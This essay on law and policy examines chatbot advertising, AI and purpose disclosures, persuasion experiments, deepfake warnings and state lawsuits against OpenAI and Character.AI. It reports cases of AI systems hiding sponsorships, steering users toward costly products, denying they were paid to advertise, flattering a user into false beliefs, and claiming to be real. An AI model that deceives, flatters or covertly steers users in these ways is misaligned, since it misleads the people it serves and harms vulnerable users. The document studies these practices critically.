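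Companies can use a conversation to choose ads even if the ads don't affect the conversation. OpenAI matches ads to what people are discussing. Google chooses ads for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, using both the question and the generated answer. Microsoft uses signals from Copilot conversations, and Meta uses what people tell its AI features to personalize ads across its apps. A user who tells Meta's chatbot about her bad back might later see a mattress ad in another app. She would know from the usual label that it was an ad, but not that she was seeing it because of what she told the chatbot.

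Companies also have to decide where in the reply to put an ad. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same ad at four points in each answer across 258 conversations and collected more than 18,000 human judgments. People generally liked the more visible positions less, and labelling the ad shifted their preference toward the end of the answer. A company that follows its users' wishes will therefore tend to put labelled ads where they are easiest to overlook. That position does little harm if the ad has no influence on the answer above it, but it would be a bad place to disclose that a payment had shaped the answer.

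### Designs that might work better

The experiment that casts doubt on labels also gives some support for separating advertising from recommendations. The neutral chatbot listed sponsored books first but had no instruction to promote them, and 26.8% of people chose one. This design eliminated more than four-fifths of the persuading chatbot's steering, while the label eliminated about a seventh. The neutral chatbot only approximates separate advertising, since the sponsored books still appeared among the recommendations and nothing identified them. Even so, the result suggests that regulators could achieve more by controlling what companies instruct a chatbot to do than by requiring a notice about it. Salvi and colleagues propose that the law separate recommendations from commercial aims, limit the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use, or have independent auditors inspect the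 agents' instructions.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical method that could keep ads separate from answers. The model first writes an answer without ads. Advertisers submit finished ads in advance and compete for the gaps between passages, and the system inserts the winning ads without changing a word of the answer. The platform can check each ad for false claims beforehand and mark exactly where it begins and ends. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they never see what a user asked.

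This would prevent a publisher from paying for more flattering descriptions. But a platform that earns more from hotel ads than from museum ads would still have a reason to train its model to write more about hotels. An auditor would have to look for that in the training, since each answer would contain no ads when the model wrote it.

If companies let payments influence answers, they should at least not leave the disclosure to the model. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, reran tests by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant's instructions mentioned a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended a sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user had asked to book the cheaper flight by name, the models still brought up the sponsored one in 42%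 of trials, and in about 72% of those they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. One of the people in Tang's experiment complained that, when asked, the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. In Salvi's labelled condition, by contrast, the shopping software added the label automatically, so the model could not omit it.

Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. If the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, presumably because it is hard to justify the expensive option when the two prices are side by side. Shoppers have to know to ask for the table, but an operator could show one by default, which would directly address the problem of chatbots that say little about rival products. A table would probably help less with books, where no difference between the options is as clear as a $700 gap in price.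 The researchers did not test the defence with real shoppers or against a chatbot firmly instructed to sell.

A table does not help someone who should not buy the product at all. In another test, a user described money troubles to an assistant promoting payday lenders. Two OpenAI models, both now old, recommended a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs. A "Sponsored" label on these recommendations would be accurate but would do very little to protect the borrower.

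Software could also detect paid content for users, as ad blockers do on websites. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained models to find ads that other models had blended into answers. The best worked very well and remained effective through most changes in advertising style. The lightweight versions, which could run on an ordinary phone or laptop, were easier to fool. Such a detector looks for text that promotes a product, so it would probably miss a chatbot that steered people by describing the alternatives without enthusiasm.

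The simplest rule would be to ban paid recommendations, or even all chatbot advertising, but a ban has drawbacks too. Ji and colleagues built an economic model of a single platform that sells both subscriptions and ads. In the model, ads can fund a useful service for people who would otherwise get none, but some paying subscribers end up worse off. Consumers as a whole can do better under a moderate limit on advertising than under no limit or a complete ban. This result is theoretical and depends on assumptions about how much ads spoil the service, but it supports addressing payments that change the answer before ads that merely appear beside it.

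## Does disclosure protect people forming opinions?

A "Sponsored" label tells a shopper that somebody paid for a recommendation. When a chatbot argues for a policy, there may be no payment to disclose, and people disagree about what users should be told instead. Defenders of labeling chatbots as AI hope that users who know they are talking to a machine will be on guard. Critics think users also need to know what view the chatbot is promoting, because they can know it is a machine and still assume it is neutral.

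### One chatbot with three introductions

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested both ideas in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the last week of July 2026, they had 1,500 UK adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot, which ran on a GPT-5.6 model, had instructions to persuade participants with facts and evidence and not to tell them it was trying to persuade them. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted two to six rounds.

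The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group saw no disclosure. The second had to spend at least ten seconds on a card stating that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group's card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and warned that it would not mention during the conversation that it was trying to persuade them. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot had no information about who had seen which disclosure, so it couldn't adapt.

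Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and only 6.3 points when the card also gave the chatbot's purpose and instructions.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the AI label made a practical difference. An ordinary significance test could not have shown that it made none, because a small or noisy study can easily miss an effect that exists. Before collecting the data, they decided to treat the two groups as practically the same if they differed by less than 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's starting positions, the estimated difference was 0.06 points. The range of differences compatible with the results (the 90% interval) ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 2.1, entirely within those limits. The label may have had a tiny effect, but probably not one large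 enough to justify a law.

Almost nobody needed the label to know they had talked with an AI. When the researchers asked people whom they had talked with, 98% to 99% in every group said an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. Nearly 30% of the people without a label remembered seeing one. Few people who were shown the label overlooked it, since 97.8% of them recalled it afterwards.

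The purpose disclosure made people argue more. About 15% of those who saw it openly disagreed with the chatbot, twice the share in the other groups. People who saw the disclosure also wrote slightly more messages, thought the conversation was more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, though they weren't significantly angrier.

The disclosure may not have told people much that they hadn't already guessed. The survey had presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", which was a fairly strong hint. Even people who saw no disclosure tended to agree that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, averaging about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, against about 5.2 for those who had read its instructions. The disclosure may have helped mostly by naming in advance the position the chatbot would argue for, so that people knew what to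 look out for. Users of a general-purpose assistant get no hint that it is trying to persuade them, so they might gain more from a notice.

The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People learned the chatbot's goal, its method and that it had been told to hide the goal, and that last fact would make most people suspicious. An honest operator would have no such instruction to disclose, so a plain notice such as "this chatbot will argue for lower speed limits" might have less effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also picked issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in an earlier experiment, and they tested one model with one style of argument. They warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. A notice about purpose is also reliable only if the operator is honest, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

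### When the label tells people something new

An AI label might do more for people who would otherwise be wrong about the source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. Among those told nothing, 39% thought the author was a human and 31% thought it was an AI, so the label did resolve real uncertainty. Around nine in ten or more of those who saw a label believed it.

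Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved about one point less than people who saw the human one, with a 95% interval from about three points less to one point more. Older participants may be an exception, as they reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one. The overall result makes it harder to explain the chatbot experiment only by saying that everyone already knew. But both labels in the message experiment presented the source as an expert, which a legal notice would not do, and few people had firm views on the policies.

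Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tried something similar with conversations. Their 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or some other belief that experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result.

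A later experiment, by contrast, found that disclosure reduced the AI's influence. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Americans and Britons with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine debate a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. People also saw the supposed human as more neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral tended to change their minds more.

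Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on questions of health, and that they had become warier of it generally by the time of the second study. Both seem plausible, but the gap may also be partly a result of who was excluded. The researchers left out 87 people who had doubted that they were talking to a human, and they acknowledge that those who remained may have been unusually easy to influence. The final groups had about 185 people each. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have made the average fall with a supposed human partner about 9 points, close to the 7 points for the AI. That assumption is extreme, but the exclusions could still explain a good part of the difference.

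Some older studies found that AI labels clearly put people off. In one experiment described in the literature review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of a message's quality do not necessarily match how much it persuades people.

The source may matter so little because these systems mostly persuade with facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) links larger falls in conspiracy beliefs to factual argument rather than rapport or storytelling. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that the effect disappeared when a chatbot argued without presenting counterevidence. If people change their minds because the evidence seems good, learning that a machine assembled it gives them little reason to change them back. Labeling might do more to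 weaken a chatbot that relied on sympathy or personal experience, because it would then matter whether anyone had actually had the experience.

An AI label is most useful when users would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a neutral person. Even then, the evidence that it helps is mixed, and when it is obvious to users that they are talking to a chatbot, the label has almost no effect on how much the chatbot influences them.

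### Writing assistants with a slant

Warning people that a system is biased does not always help either. *Sneaky*, in Science News Explores, describes experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays about social issues. Some used an AI assistant whose suggested completions favoured one side, and their own views moved toward that side. According to Scientific American, this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text. People tended not to notice that the suggestions were biased or that their views had changed.

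In one experiment, the researchers warned some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in people's opinions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

Two differences might explain why this result seems to conflict with the chatbot experiment, where a disclosure halved the effect. First, the chatbot's users learned exactly which position it would push, while Naaman describes telling people to be careful because the AI was biased. A person who gets that advice and then sees nothing wrong with the suggestions doesn't know what to correct for. Second, the chatbot made arguments, which people can answer, and those who knew its purpose did so more often. The writing assistant suggested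 endings for half-finished sentences, which gave people much less to answer. Researchers could find out which difference matters by giving users of the writing assistant a notice that names the side it favors.

### Fake videos that people know are fake

It may still be reasonable to accept a sound argument after learning who made it. But a fabricated confession is no evidence, so anyone who knows it is fake ought to ignore it.

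Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments on whether warnings stop deepfakes from influencing viewers. In two of them, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in the third, a vegan influencer appeared to admit eating meat. Some viewers first read a warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake. Between 47% and 56% of them still judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason. In the first experiment, only 12% did so in a comparison group that heard background noise over the incriminating words.

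Disbelieving the warning explains only some of this. In the first experiment, 52 of the people who saw the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 relied on it anyway. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the set-up may have confused people, because the official was himself invented. Some may have taken the confession as part of the story, just as a cinema audience believes a character is guilty while knowing that the film is fiction.

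*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. A deepfake witness accused a politician of driving away from a crash. The warning made people less inclined to think him guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. The researchers suspect that people hold on to a discredited accusation because without it they have no account of who was driving. A warning might then work better if it came with the true explanation, where there is one.

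Other studies show that people can take in a label and still be affected by the content. Participants in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) remembered very accurately which statements had come from videos labelled as deepfakes. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe videos of politicians were real but did not restore the politicians' reputations. The bad impression had mostly faded by the end of the week.

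### What a fall in persuasion proves

The fall from 13 points to 6 is hard to count as protection, because most of what people resisted after reading the chatbot's instructions was true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put its 12,681 factual claims through an automated fact-checking procedure, which classed 95.7% of them as accurate.

People who read the card may still have been right to resist the chatbot. A chatbot instructed to argue one side can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, and a sensible person discounts an advocate's case because she assumes she hasn't heard the other side. But people who read the card also felt colder toward the chatbot, and someone who disliked it after reading the card would have changed her opinion less whatever it said.

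Distrust can produce this kind of result. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the mainstream view among academic economists and to remain truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favouring the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

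People who saw the strongest warning corrected their views 28% less than people who saw none. Among those who had strongly held a misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who were warned. Economists' views on rent control are open to dispute, but by the researchers' own standard, the warning left people wrong more often. The warned participants also wrote and argued more, much like those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. Arguing back is poor evidence of better judgement, because people can argue just as energetically for a mistake.

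Disclosing a chatbot's actual instructions is fairer than hinting at its politics, and it gives people a better reason for doubt. It could still have the same drawback when the instructions serve a good cause. If a health agency ran a chatbot to correct myths about vaccines, it would have to announce that the chatbot was trying to change people's minds, and some people would keep believing the myths as a result.

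A disclosure can also prevent deception without changing the opinion a user ends up with. Suppose a road safety charity's chatbot first says that it will argue for lower speed limits. A user who reads this, considers the evidence and agrees has not been misled about which position the chatbot favors. That is the test in the law of deception, which doesn't require her to resist an argument she has understood.

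How well people understand a disclosure can differ sharply from how much it helps them resist influence. In the chatbot experiment, 79% of the people who saw the purpose disclosure correctly recalled it afterwards. That notice halved the chatbot's influence, but it would probably fail a confusion audit that allowed no more than 10% of users to be mistaken. The AI label, which had no effect on the chatbot's influence, would easily pass the same audit.

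The fall in persuasion is better evidence that a hidden aim is material, because people responded differently to what they read once they learned about the aim. Consumer law probably doesn't cover a campaign that tries to change opinions about a policy but sells nothing. But a company that secretly had its paid assistant argue for a policy would be selling a product, and these results suggest that its customers would treat the answers differently if they knew.

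### Telling judgement from distrust

Researchers can test whether a disclosure improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious by using both true and false claims. A chatbot could give everyone the same mixture of equally plausible claims, with half the people also seeing a disclosure. Suppose that people who don't see it believe 70% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, a gap of 10 points. If people who see it believe 65% and 40%, the gap grows to 25 points and they are judging better. If they believe 55% and 45%, the gap is still 10 points and the disclosure has only made them more suspicious. The researchers would have to correct the false claims afterwards.

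Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment came close to this, because some people saw the deepfake and others saw a real recording of the same confession. The table gives the share of viewers who judged the official guilty because of the video.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

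The general warning seems to have reduced reliance on the deepfake more than on the real recording. That would be a good sign, but each group had only about 40 people, and their ratings of his guilt gave no significant evidence that the warnings affected the two videos differently. The general warning also did not detectably change whether people thought the deepfake was fake, so it is hard to see how it could have led them to discount the deepfake in particular. In the bottom right of the table, the warning was false, and it still stopped about a quarter of the viewers who would have relied on the real recording from doing so.

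Suspicion of a video may also spread to whatever accompanies it. In the experiment where a voiceover introduced the accusing witness, people who had read the deepfake warning rated the voiceover as less reliable too. That may have been sensible, since the voiceover was part of the video they had been warned about.

When a chatbot says almost nothing false, the main problem is what it leaves out, which a comparison of true and false claims would miss. A better benchmark would be a group of people who heard the best evidence on both sides. If their support for the policy rose by 5 points, a disclosure that cut the chatbot's effect from 13 points to 6 would have brought people close to the view they would have held with fuller information. If it rose by 12 points, the same disclosure would have made them much too suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no such group, so their experiment can't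 show whether an effect of 6.3 points was too large or too small.

Testing people later, when no notice is on the screen, would also be useful. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve their ability to spot it themselves. Worse, if users come to expect a notice from every chatbot with an agenda, they may become easier to persuade when an operator illegally leaves it out. Spearing and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some misleading content can lead people to assume that unlabelled content is accurate, though other studies find that warnings reduce trust in true and false content alike.

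## Whose understanding counts when the audience is vulnerable or addressed one by one

The people in these experiments were mostly adult volunteers, and the results are averages. A company could pass every such test and still mislead a thirteen-year-old, or a man who has barely slept since his wife left him. People disagree about whether the law should judge what a chatbot tells such users by the same standard it applies to everyone else. A single standard is predictable, and it avoids restricting everyone to what is safe for the most credulous user. But a general-purpose chatbot serves all these people through the same interface and adjusts its replies to each of them, so the typical member of its audience is hard to identify.

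### Aiming at a group, affecting it and recognizing a member

The FTC judges a practice from a particular group's point of view if the company directs the practice at that group or if the practice mainly affects that group. This test is fairly easy to apply to an app full of cartoon characters. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, mentions chatbots based on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Users made some of the app's characters, but the company hosted them and could hardly claim that it intended them only for adults.

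ChatGPT is a harder case because its audience is the general public. Suppose that 15% of a chatbot's users are under 18, and that its manner gives half of them, but almost no adults, a false belief about it. It has misled about 7.5% of its users, which is below the roughly 10% that courts usually require to find deception. If a court considers only the minors, the figure is 50%. The outcome could therefore depend on how the court defines the audience.

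An enforcer can avoid this problem by challenging something narrower than the whole product. The *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI cites a LinkedIn post assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and features that Florida says OpenAI aimed at minors. OpenAI has also offered a version designed for teenagers since August, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A court could ask how a reasonable parent would understand the post and how a reasonable teenager would understand the teenage version.

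A company can also affect a group without targeting it. Florida cites research in which 20% of preteens, and 9% of children aged eight or nine, used AI chatbots, and it alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check ages. OpenAI could evidently foresee that children would use it. Under the American rule, that probably doesn't make the child's view the test, since children are still a small part of the audience. Foreseeability matters more for omissions and penalties. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

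Finally, unlike a newspaper advertisement, a chatbot can receive information during a conversation that shows a user to be vulnerable. Kentucky repeats a report by *60 Minutes* that Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13, had told Character.AI's chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself. The app did not alert her parents or seek help. Saying that no employee read the messages is a poor defence if the company's software used them. Florida describes a memory feature that OpenAI introduced in 2024 and left on by default, which uses past conversations to tailor ChatGPT's replies. If a system can use a girl's age to make its replies more appealing to her, its maker can't easily claim that it had no way to use her age to protect her.

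It would be sensible to judge each message by what the system should have detected about the user by then. A shopping chatbot could treat the woman buying for her father as an ordinary adult until she mentioned that he was dying, and would have to take more care from then on. This rule would produce some false alarms, because a novelist may write as a frightened child. It would also give companies a reason to examine their users more closely, which some people would dislike. A rule that applied only when a company actually knew about the vulnerability would instead reward companies for not finding out. Florida makes a similar complaint against OpenAI about children's privacy. It cites a federal rule that requires a parent's consent once a service actually knows that a user is under 13, and accuses OpenAI of ignoring what it knows.

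### Foreseeable groups, biased consumers and universal vulnerability

The European clause on vulnerable groups depends on foreseeability, so an authority does not have to show that OpenAI wanted children as customers. But it applies only when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour of that group alone. If a chatbot flatters people into buying subscriptions, the clause may not apply even if children give in twice as often as adults, because adults give in too. The authority would then have to show that the flattery affects the average consumer. The clause also suits children better than people in distress, since a man whose wife has just left him is not obviously infirm or credulous. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover him more easily.

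The average consumer in EU law may be less clear-headed than critics feared. *Compass Banca* (2024), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned an Italian lender that offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority had treated this as an aggressive practice. Italy's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory, or someone whose decisions suffer from limited information and the way a seller presents the options.

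The Court kept the familiar definition of the average consumer but added that this consumer's decisions may still be impaired by cognitive biases. An authority that points to a bias must still establish that, in the circumstances, the practice was likely to affect a reasonably careful person enough to materially distort her behaviour. Selling the loan and the insurance together was therefore not automatically aggressive. Once an authority had properly found a practice unfair, it could in principle require the lender to leave a cooling-off period between the two signatures, unless a less burdensome measure would work equally well.

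This ruling is useful for chatbots because the evidence it requires already exists in some cases. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that promoted unlabelled sponsored books steered ordinary adults, most of whom noticed no bias. An authority with a similar result for a chatbot in public use would not need to identify a vulnerable group. The ruling does much less to protect a child who believes something no adult would, because a child's inexperience is not a bias of the average consumer.

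The legal scholar Natali Helberger and her colleagues go much further in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), arguing that digital markets make practically every consumer vulnerable. They say this vulnerability comes mainly from the consumer's relationship with a company that designs the setting in which she chooses, collects data about her and can keep experimenting until it finds what works on her. A law professor shopping late at night can be vulnerable in this way, so it makes little sense to treat vulnerability as an exception that applies to a few groups.

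They are right about the imbalance, and a chatbot increases it, since people tell it things they would never type into a shop's search box. But if everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer identifies who needs more protection. A child and a solicitor using the shopping chatbot face the same company with the same data, but only the solicitor knows what a publisher is. The argument better supports changing who has to prove what. The law could require a company that tailors its persuasion to individuals to show that it did not exploit their weaknesses, because only the company can see what it did. The courts would still need a separate standard for children.

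### When every user gets a different message

Suppose the shopping chatbot recommends the same sponsored history of the French Revolution to three people. It tells the woman buying for her father that the book is consoling, a student that it will help with his exam, and a retired teacher that it challenges what she taught for thirty years. Each description may be fair, but no customer sees the other two, so nobody notices that the chatbot is promoting the same book to each of them for a different reason.

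The FTC usually starts from one advertisement that everyone sees. When a chatbot recommends a book to three customers because of a hidden payment, each customer sees a different conversation, and the operator could argue that the conversations share no net impression. But all three customers probably think the chatbot chose the book because it suited them, and an enforcer should define the claim by that shared false belief, even though the wording differs. This works for hidden payments because the same instruction shapes every conversation. It works less well when a chatbot, without being instructed to, tells one person something it has told nobody else.

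Florida describes such a case. Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, was discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. Over several weeks it told him he had made a historic discovery and had broken modern cryptography. It also said he would need the paid version to develop his theory, and he subscribed at once. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said no. He eventually learned that ChatGPT had made it all up.

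The test is whether a consumer acts reasonably *in the circumstances*, and Brooks's circumstances included weeks of encouragement. He also asked questions, as a sensible person would. A stranger who read only the last of those messages would miss this and think he was like the customer who believes all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A court could imagine a reasonable person who had received the same messages in the same order, and leave out whatever was peculiar to Brooks. If it included all his peculiarities, it would only be asking whether he was fooled, and companies would lose their protection against claims based on foolish readings.

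The same approach helps with groups. If a system calls the book consoling because the customer is grieving, the relevant audience is grieving customers, and the standard is a reasonable grieving person. The company has in effect defined the audience by choosing what to tell it. The rule that a significant minority is enough can then apply to everyone the system treated in roughly the same way, so the audience does not have to shrink to one person.

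To show any of this, an enforcer would need much more than a screenshot:

- The conversation from the beginning, with whatever the system had stored about the user from earlier ones.
- The operator's instructions to the system and the version of the model, since either may have changed by the time anyone complains.
- Any labels the system had attached to the user, such as an estimated age or a warning sign of distress, with the time at which it attached them.
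- The company's own experiments, which may show that it kept a style of reply because vulnerable people responded to it.

Logs record what happened to one person but not why. To find out whether grief changed the sales pitch, investigators could run the same request 1,000 times with a mention of the father's illness and 1,000 times without it. If the chatbot recommended the paid book in 60% of the first set and 30% of the second, chance could account for only about four points of the 30-point difference. Investigators would need to test the version that customers used, and perhaps only the operator still has it.

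That test would measure the system's behaviour, and the enforcer would still have to show what customers believed. A copy test is difficult here because nobody can ethically recruit suicidal teenagers and mislead them. Psychologists could instead give expert evidence on how a distressed person would probably interpret a message. Former users could also describe what they believed, though hindsight may distort their answers.

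Public chat logs are weak evidence about typical users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined Brooks's conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, according to Florida. This is strong evidence about Brooks's case, but it provides almost no evidence about a typical user's. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But "yes" is often the right answer, and the conversations may not be representative because users chose to share them.

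The states can demand better records. New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June for a coalition of 42 states, according to Harvey (2026), *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that the inquiry covers how ChatGPT deals with young users, whether its design encourages excessive use, and whether existing protections are enough for other people at risk. Kentucky had already obtained internal documents from Character Technologies, but because the company had marked them confidential, the state blacked out much of what it used from them in its public complaint, including many of the chats.

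### What the states allege

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by lawyers at O'Melveny, says Kentucky was the first state to sue over an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November, also accusing it of deceptive safety claims (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

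The Kentucky and Florida complaints both mix several kinds of alleged deception.

| Alleged deception | Kentucky against Character.AI | Florida against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about safety | The app is safe, age-appropriate and responsibly moderated | ChatGPT is safe, and OpenAI tests its safety adequately |
| False claims about ability | A founder said it would greatly help lonely or depressed people | ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks |
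| Risks left out | Chatbots encourage self-harm and sexual conversations, and parental controls barely work | Risks to children of self-harm, addiction, violence and cognitive decline |
| Human-like design | Chatbots imitate people and assure users that they are real | ChatGPT uses "I", emotional language and other human features |

Kentucky and Florida both pay attention to children, but neither state asks the court to adopt a child's point of view in its deception count. Kentucky says that the company was likely to mislead "reasonable consumers", and Florida uses the ordinary test of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. In a separate count about unfair practices, Kentucky accuses the company of targeting minors and exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

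This makes sense for the safety claims. A thirteen-year-old is unlikely to read a company's safety page, and many of these assurances are meant for her parents, who decide whether she may use the app. If a reasonable parent would take the assurances to mean that the chatbot won't discuss suicide methods with their child, and it does, the company has misled an ordinary adult. So the state doesn't need a special rule for vulnerable audiences, even though the child suffers the harm.

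### False promises of safety

The safety claims resemble familiar deception cases because the state can compare the company's words with the product's behaviour. Some of the claims are vague. Florida objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a court might treat as puffery, and to Altman's boast that ChatGPT-5 was like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Kentucky quotes firmer statements from Character.AI, which promised not to allow content that glorifies self-harm and said that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". The company could describe the second statement as an aim, but that would be harder to argue if a company told parents that its product was safe for teenagers.

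The states also have to show that the claims were false, and a few terrible conversations among billions might not be enough, because no parent reasonably expects a perfect product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* quotes OpenAI's reply that "no system can be perfect" and that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. Much will depend on how often those protections failed and what OpenAI knew about the failures. Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies had data about the risks to minors that nobody outside the company could see. If that is true, the company's failure to disclose this data could be easier to prove than a false statement.

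Both companies have since changed their products. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, but Kentucky says users can still get around this with a false birth date. According to Fortune, the events alleged in the October suits may all predate OpenAI's version for teenagers. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended. The changes could affect what a court orders for the future, but they don't make earlier claims true.

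Florida wants, among other things, an order that stops OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. If the state won on this point alone, OpenAI could comply by deleting some marketing, without changing how the chatbot talks to teenagers. The claim about human-like design matters because it concerns the conversation itself.

### Whether a human manner is a false claim

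Florida lists human-like language among OpenAI's false representations. It argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its imitation of emotion lead some people, especially the young, to confuse it with a person. It adds that people who know it is a machine may still think it is an "actual aware artificial intelligence" rather than a tool that imitates the language of one. A notice that the user is talking to an AI corrects only the confusion with a person. Even if the notice were repeated every three hours, she would not learn from it whether the AI feels anything.

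The claim that people mistake ChatGPT for a person is weak for most adults. Almost all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew that they had talked to an AI, even without a label. Florida cites a 2025 experiment in which people picked one of OpenAI's models as the human more often than they picked the actual human. But those people had to work out which of two hidden partners was the machine, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT already knows they are talking to one.

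The claim about awareness is harder to prove. A chatbot's use of "I" is weak support for it, because a cash machine that displays "I can't read your card" misleads nobody. A chatbot that tells a user it missed her while she was away comes much closer to making a false statement about itself. An enforcer would want a survey of how many users take such remarks literally, with separate figures for adults and teenagers. Florida offers no such survey in its argument about human-like language.

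Kentucky has stronger facts because some of Character.AI's chatbots allegedly told users outright that they were real. The company displayed disclaimers, which it made more prominent in late 2024, and it could also cite its help page, where it wrote that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". But that page addressed whether a real person was behind the keyboard, so some users had evidently wondered. If a chatbot then tells a worried child that it is real, its answer contradicts the banner above it and is more recent and more specific. In *Walters*, by contrast, ChatGPT's replies had supported the general warning on the screen.

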